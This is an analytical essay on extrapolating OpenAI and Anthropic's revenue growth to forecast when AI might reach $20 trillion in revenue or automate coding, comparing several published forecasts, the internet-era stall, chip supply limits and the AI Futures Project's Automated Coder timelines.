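In the most recent of these extrapolations, from August 2026, You and Bye calculated that if the revenue of the leading AI companies kept tripling every year, it would match the size of the world economy in about six years. Within four years, it would be growing by as much each year as the world economy does now. They say they extrapolated "very naively" and don't consider the result a reasonable forecast. They use it to show that either growth slows within six years or AI dramatically reshapes the economy.

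Over the following three months, combined revenue grew by about 25%, which is 2.4-fold a year and below the pace they assumed.

| Forecast | Growth assumed | Target | Date reached | Revenue since the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, constant growth | About 2-fold (Nvidia) | $20 trillion | 2032–2033 | On track |
| Erdil, slowing growth | Falls 30% per doubling (Nvidia) | $20 trillion | About 2045 | Ahead |
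| Greenblatt | 3-fold | $600 billion in the US | 2029 | Ahead |
| AI Futures Project | 4.1-fold | $100 trillion | End of 2031 | Ahead |
| You and Bye | 3-fold | World GDP | About 2032 | Slightly behind |

This is a good record for a crude method, but it covers only the start of each curve. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is still less than 1% of $20 trillion, and growth that later levels off can look exponential at first.

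### How much slowing matters

If combined revenue tripled every year from its August 2026 figure of $105 billion, it would reach $20 trillion in 4.8 years. The first doubling would take 7.6 months. If growth started at that pace but its rate fell by 30% with each doubling, as in Erdil's middle case, each doubling would take 1.43 times as long as the one before. The eighth doubling would take almost eight years, and revenue would reach $20 trillion in about 21 years.

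| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Time from $105 billion to $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8 years |
| 10% | 7 years |
| 20% | 11 years |
| 30% | 21 years |
| 50% (linear growth) | About 120 years |

If the growth rate of AI companies' revenue fell by 10% with each doubling, revenue would reach $20 trillion in 2033. Even if the rate fell by 20% with each doubling, revenue would reach that level in the late 2030s. Erdil argues that the exact 30% doesn't matter, because any slowdown on top of the exponential trend would put full automation decades away, but that isn't true of AI companies' revenue in 2026.

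Slowing growth delays the later shares most. If revenue keeps tripling every year, it takes a year and a half to go from $4 trillion to $20 trillion. If the growth rate falls 30% each time revenue doubles, it takes almost 13 years.

These paths will be hard to tell apart for at least a year. Steady tripling would bring combined revenue to $315 billion by August 2027, while growth that slowed by 30% per doubling would bring it to about $280 billion. That gap of roughly $35 billion isn't much larger than the $20 billion gap that accounting differences created between reports of OpenAI's revenue in autumn 2026. The difference would be obvious by August 2028, when the two paths would reach about $945 billion and $540 billion.

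### The growth rate in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate has grown so unevenly recently that the choice of period can move the projected date of reaching $20 trillion by almost four years. The table shows the date implied by each period's growth, converted to a yearly rate.

| Period | Combined run rate | Growth at a yearly rate | $20 trillion reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold | Spring 2031 |
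| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.6-fold | Spring 2030 |
| January–March 2026 | $30 billion to $55 billion | 11-fold | Autumn 2028 |
| April–July 2026 | $55 billion to $105 billion | 7-fold | Spring 2029 |
| August–October 2026 | $105 billion to $131 billion | 2.4-fold | Mid-2032 |

You and Bye noticed the first signs of slowing within 2026, but they warn that the dates and amounts behind such figures are too uncertain to take literally. Still, the fall from 7-fold to 2.4-fold is too large for a few misdated reports to explain on their own.

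Anthropic's accounts, which don't rely on leaks, also show a slowdown. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue 4.6-fold in a year. But quarterly revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and only $5.4 billion in the third, according to the research firm Sacra, so growth was slower than linear.

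Price cuts explain little of this. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%.

The slowdown may also be temporary. Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October, equivalent to almost 5-fold growth a year. OpenAI's was flat in October and November, but the company says its revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. She also describes growing competition from Google, whose latest model is gaining market share, and Amazon, which released an open model. If customers leave OpenAI for Google, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic falls even though AI does as much work as before.

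### Will AI revenue stall as internet revenue did?

Most companies that grow this fast soon slow down. You and Bye note that it is extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue to more than double that revenue in a year. They quote Exponential View's observation that software companies usually plateau within a year or two of finding a product that sells well. On that precedent, growth at OpenAI and Anthropic should have slowed once their revenue reached a few billion dollars.

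One reason they didn't may be that their product keeps changing. Most companies make modest improvements to a successful product, while AI companies have repeatedly released models that can do work the previous ones couldn't. Some forecasters have suggested watching whether AI companies' revenue still more than doubles each year when it is around $100 billion. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has done so, although neither company has reached $100 billion alone.

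Erdil's main precedent for a stall in revenue growth is the internet industry. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000. After the dot-com boom ended, growth slowed about tenfold. Erdil puts today's revenue below $10 trillion, which he counts as at most two more doublings since 2000 after inflation.

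In 2000, the extrapolation formula would have implied that internet revenue, if it kept doubling, would match world GDP of about $34 trillion in 5.4 years. That result is absurd, and it shows that ten years of steady growth were not enough to predict the next five.

The internet mainly changed how people communicate, shop and find information, and once most people and firms were online, fewer new uses remained. AI could in principle do any cognitive work, so it has far more room to grow. AI revenue has also been growing faster than internet revenue did. But AI may not become reliable enough to meet the potential demand. By Erdil's figures, the internet industry was also already several times the size of today's AI industry when its growth stalled. If AI revenue also stalled at $800 billion and sellers captured 30% of the value, AI would have automated about 13% of remote work.

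No industry has grown to the size of GDP, and AI might never do so even if it automates everything. This is because spending on a task usually shrinks as a share of the economy once machines make it cheap. Competition among AI sellers might push prices so low that AI does all remote work for a few hundred billion dollars a year. The revenue that would mark AGI is therefore unclear, and a plateau in revenue wouldn't prove that automation had stopped.

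The supply of chips sets a more immediate limit. In early 2025, Erdil estimated that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent of computing power. That figure hadn't risen since ChatGPT appeared, even though the models had improved dramatically, so all the growth in revenue had come from running more chips.

That still seems to be roughly true. In early 2026, customers were paying about $120 billion a year for generative AI, and the world had AI chips equal to about 15 million H100s, so annual revenue was about $8,000 per H100-equivalent. If revenue per chip stays at that level, revenue can grow only as fast as computing power. If computing power doubles every nine months, it grows 2.5-fold a year, which is close to the growth in the latest three months. Revenue of $20 trillion would need the equivalent of 2.5 billion H100s, which the world would have in mid-2031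 at that pace. Faster growth would require more revenue per chip, and slower chip production would delay the date.

### Progress, spread and the surge in coding

Revenue can grow because AI improves or because more people start using what already exists. You and Bye argue that whether the trend continues depends partly on how these two combine. If each new level of ability starts its own wave of adoption, revenue can keep rising as long as AI keeps improving. If there is only one wave, growth will slow once most potential customers use AI.

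They think that if combined revenue passed $300 billion by August 2027 and AI then stopped improving, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry as its use spread. At 30% value capture, $1 trillion corresponds to about 17% of the pay for remote work. On that assumption, AI close to today's level could eventually do about that share of remote work without further breakthroughs, and the rest would depend on progress.

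The growth of 2026 may also come from a single surge. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised its annualised revenue more than tenfold in 2023, to $1 billion. Growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. You and Bye suggest that coding agents may be following the same pattern. They date the coding surge to late 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and agents became good enough for many programmers to rely on.

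If so, revenue will slow as programmers finish adopting agents, unless AI passes another threshold, such as taking on large projects or broadly automating office work outside programming. A series of surges can look like one smooth exponential over a long period, but nobody knows how many surges are left or how long the gaps between them will be. The slowdown since August is consistent with both the end of the coding surge and a gap before the next one, so we can't tell from it which view is right.

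AI revenue can also rise without AI becoming more capable. In comments on a post by the AI Futures Project, one reader pointed out that much of the AI revenue of 2026 comes from companies' pilot projects and from computing deals that the sellers finance. Anthropic's high customer retention is evidence against the point about pilots, but seller financing could still inflate the revenue trend. Another reader argued that competition between similar models could hold revenue down no matter how capable the models became.

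### Using revenue to date the automation of coding

One way to deal with this is to extrapolate capability and use revenue only to decide how much capability is enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) does this for a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

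Their post for the AI Futures Project describes the steps:

1. They fit a curve that relates the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to capability, measured on Epoch AI's index of many tests. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index.
2. They guess how much revenue the leading developer would have when it first achieved an Automated Coder.
3. The curve converts that revenue into a score on the index, and from there into effective compute.
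4. They simulate when effective compute will reach that level, allowing for slower construction of data centres and for AI that speeds up its own development.

Suppose the leading developer earns $65 billion a year and the Automated Coder milestone corresponds to $650 billion, an invented figure. The curve puts $650 billion 15 points higher on the index than $65 billion. In August 2026, the index was rising by 15 points a year, so the milestone would be a year away at that rate.

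This method has an advantage over extrapolating revenue through time, because the simulation also delays revenue if a chip shortage slows AI progress. But it assumes that the relationship between capability and revenue stays the same. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that revenue also depends on companies' profit margins and how much computing power they use to serve customers, and that the curve may not be exponential.

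They allow for this by assuming slower growth than the recent trend. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but they expected growth to slow soon and used 5- to 7-fold a year as their median for current growth. Even that looks too high for the months since. At that rate, annualised revenue would have risen from $65 billion at the end of July to between $97 billion and $106 billion at the end of October, but it reached only $81 billion.

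Their forecast uses three methods: revenue, the length of programming tasks AI can complete, and uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They give uplift the most weight because it is clearer what level of uplift would correspond to an Automated Coder. According to the reader comments, uplift has a weight of 49.9% in Kokotajlo's forecast, which leaves about half for the other two methods combined.

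The simple version of the uplift method uses the same formula as the revenue forecasts. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes engineers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He expects that gain to double every five months, and thinks a 20-fold speed-up, a gain of 19, would mark the arrival of the Automated Coder. Getting from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

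All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because every method relies on guesses by the same people, who admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. After adjusting for factors outside the model, the forecasters also disagreed with each other, with median dates of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 90th percentile was 2070.

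An Automated Coder, an AI that can write all of an AI company's code, would not automate 20% of cognitive work by itself, since programming is a small part of what people are paid to do. The date it arrives matters for the larger shares mainly if it speeds up AI research, as Davidson's model assumes.

By November, the same group expected much faster progress, and revenue played little part in the change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. None of the simple extrapolations they list uses revenue. If nobody deliberately slows AI development, they now see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

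The revenue trend can't confirm a forecast like that in time. Even at 30% value capture, doing all remote work would earn AI sellers about $6 trillion a year. To reach that by the end of 2027, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate would have to rise 46-fold. If the forecast is right, AI will be able to do the work well before many customers are paying for it, and the extrapolation formula will date widespread use years after AI gains the capability.
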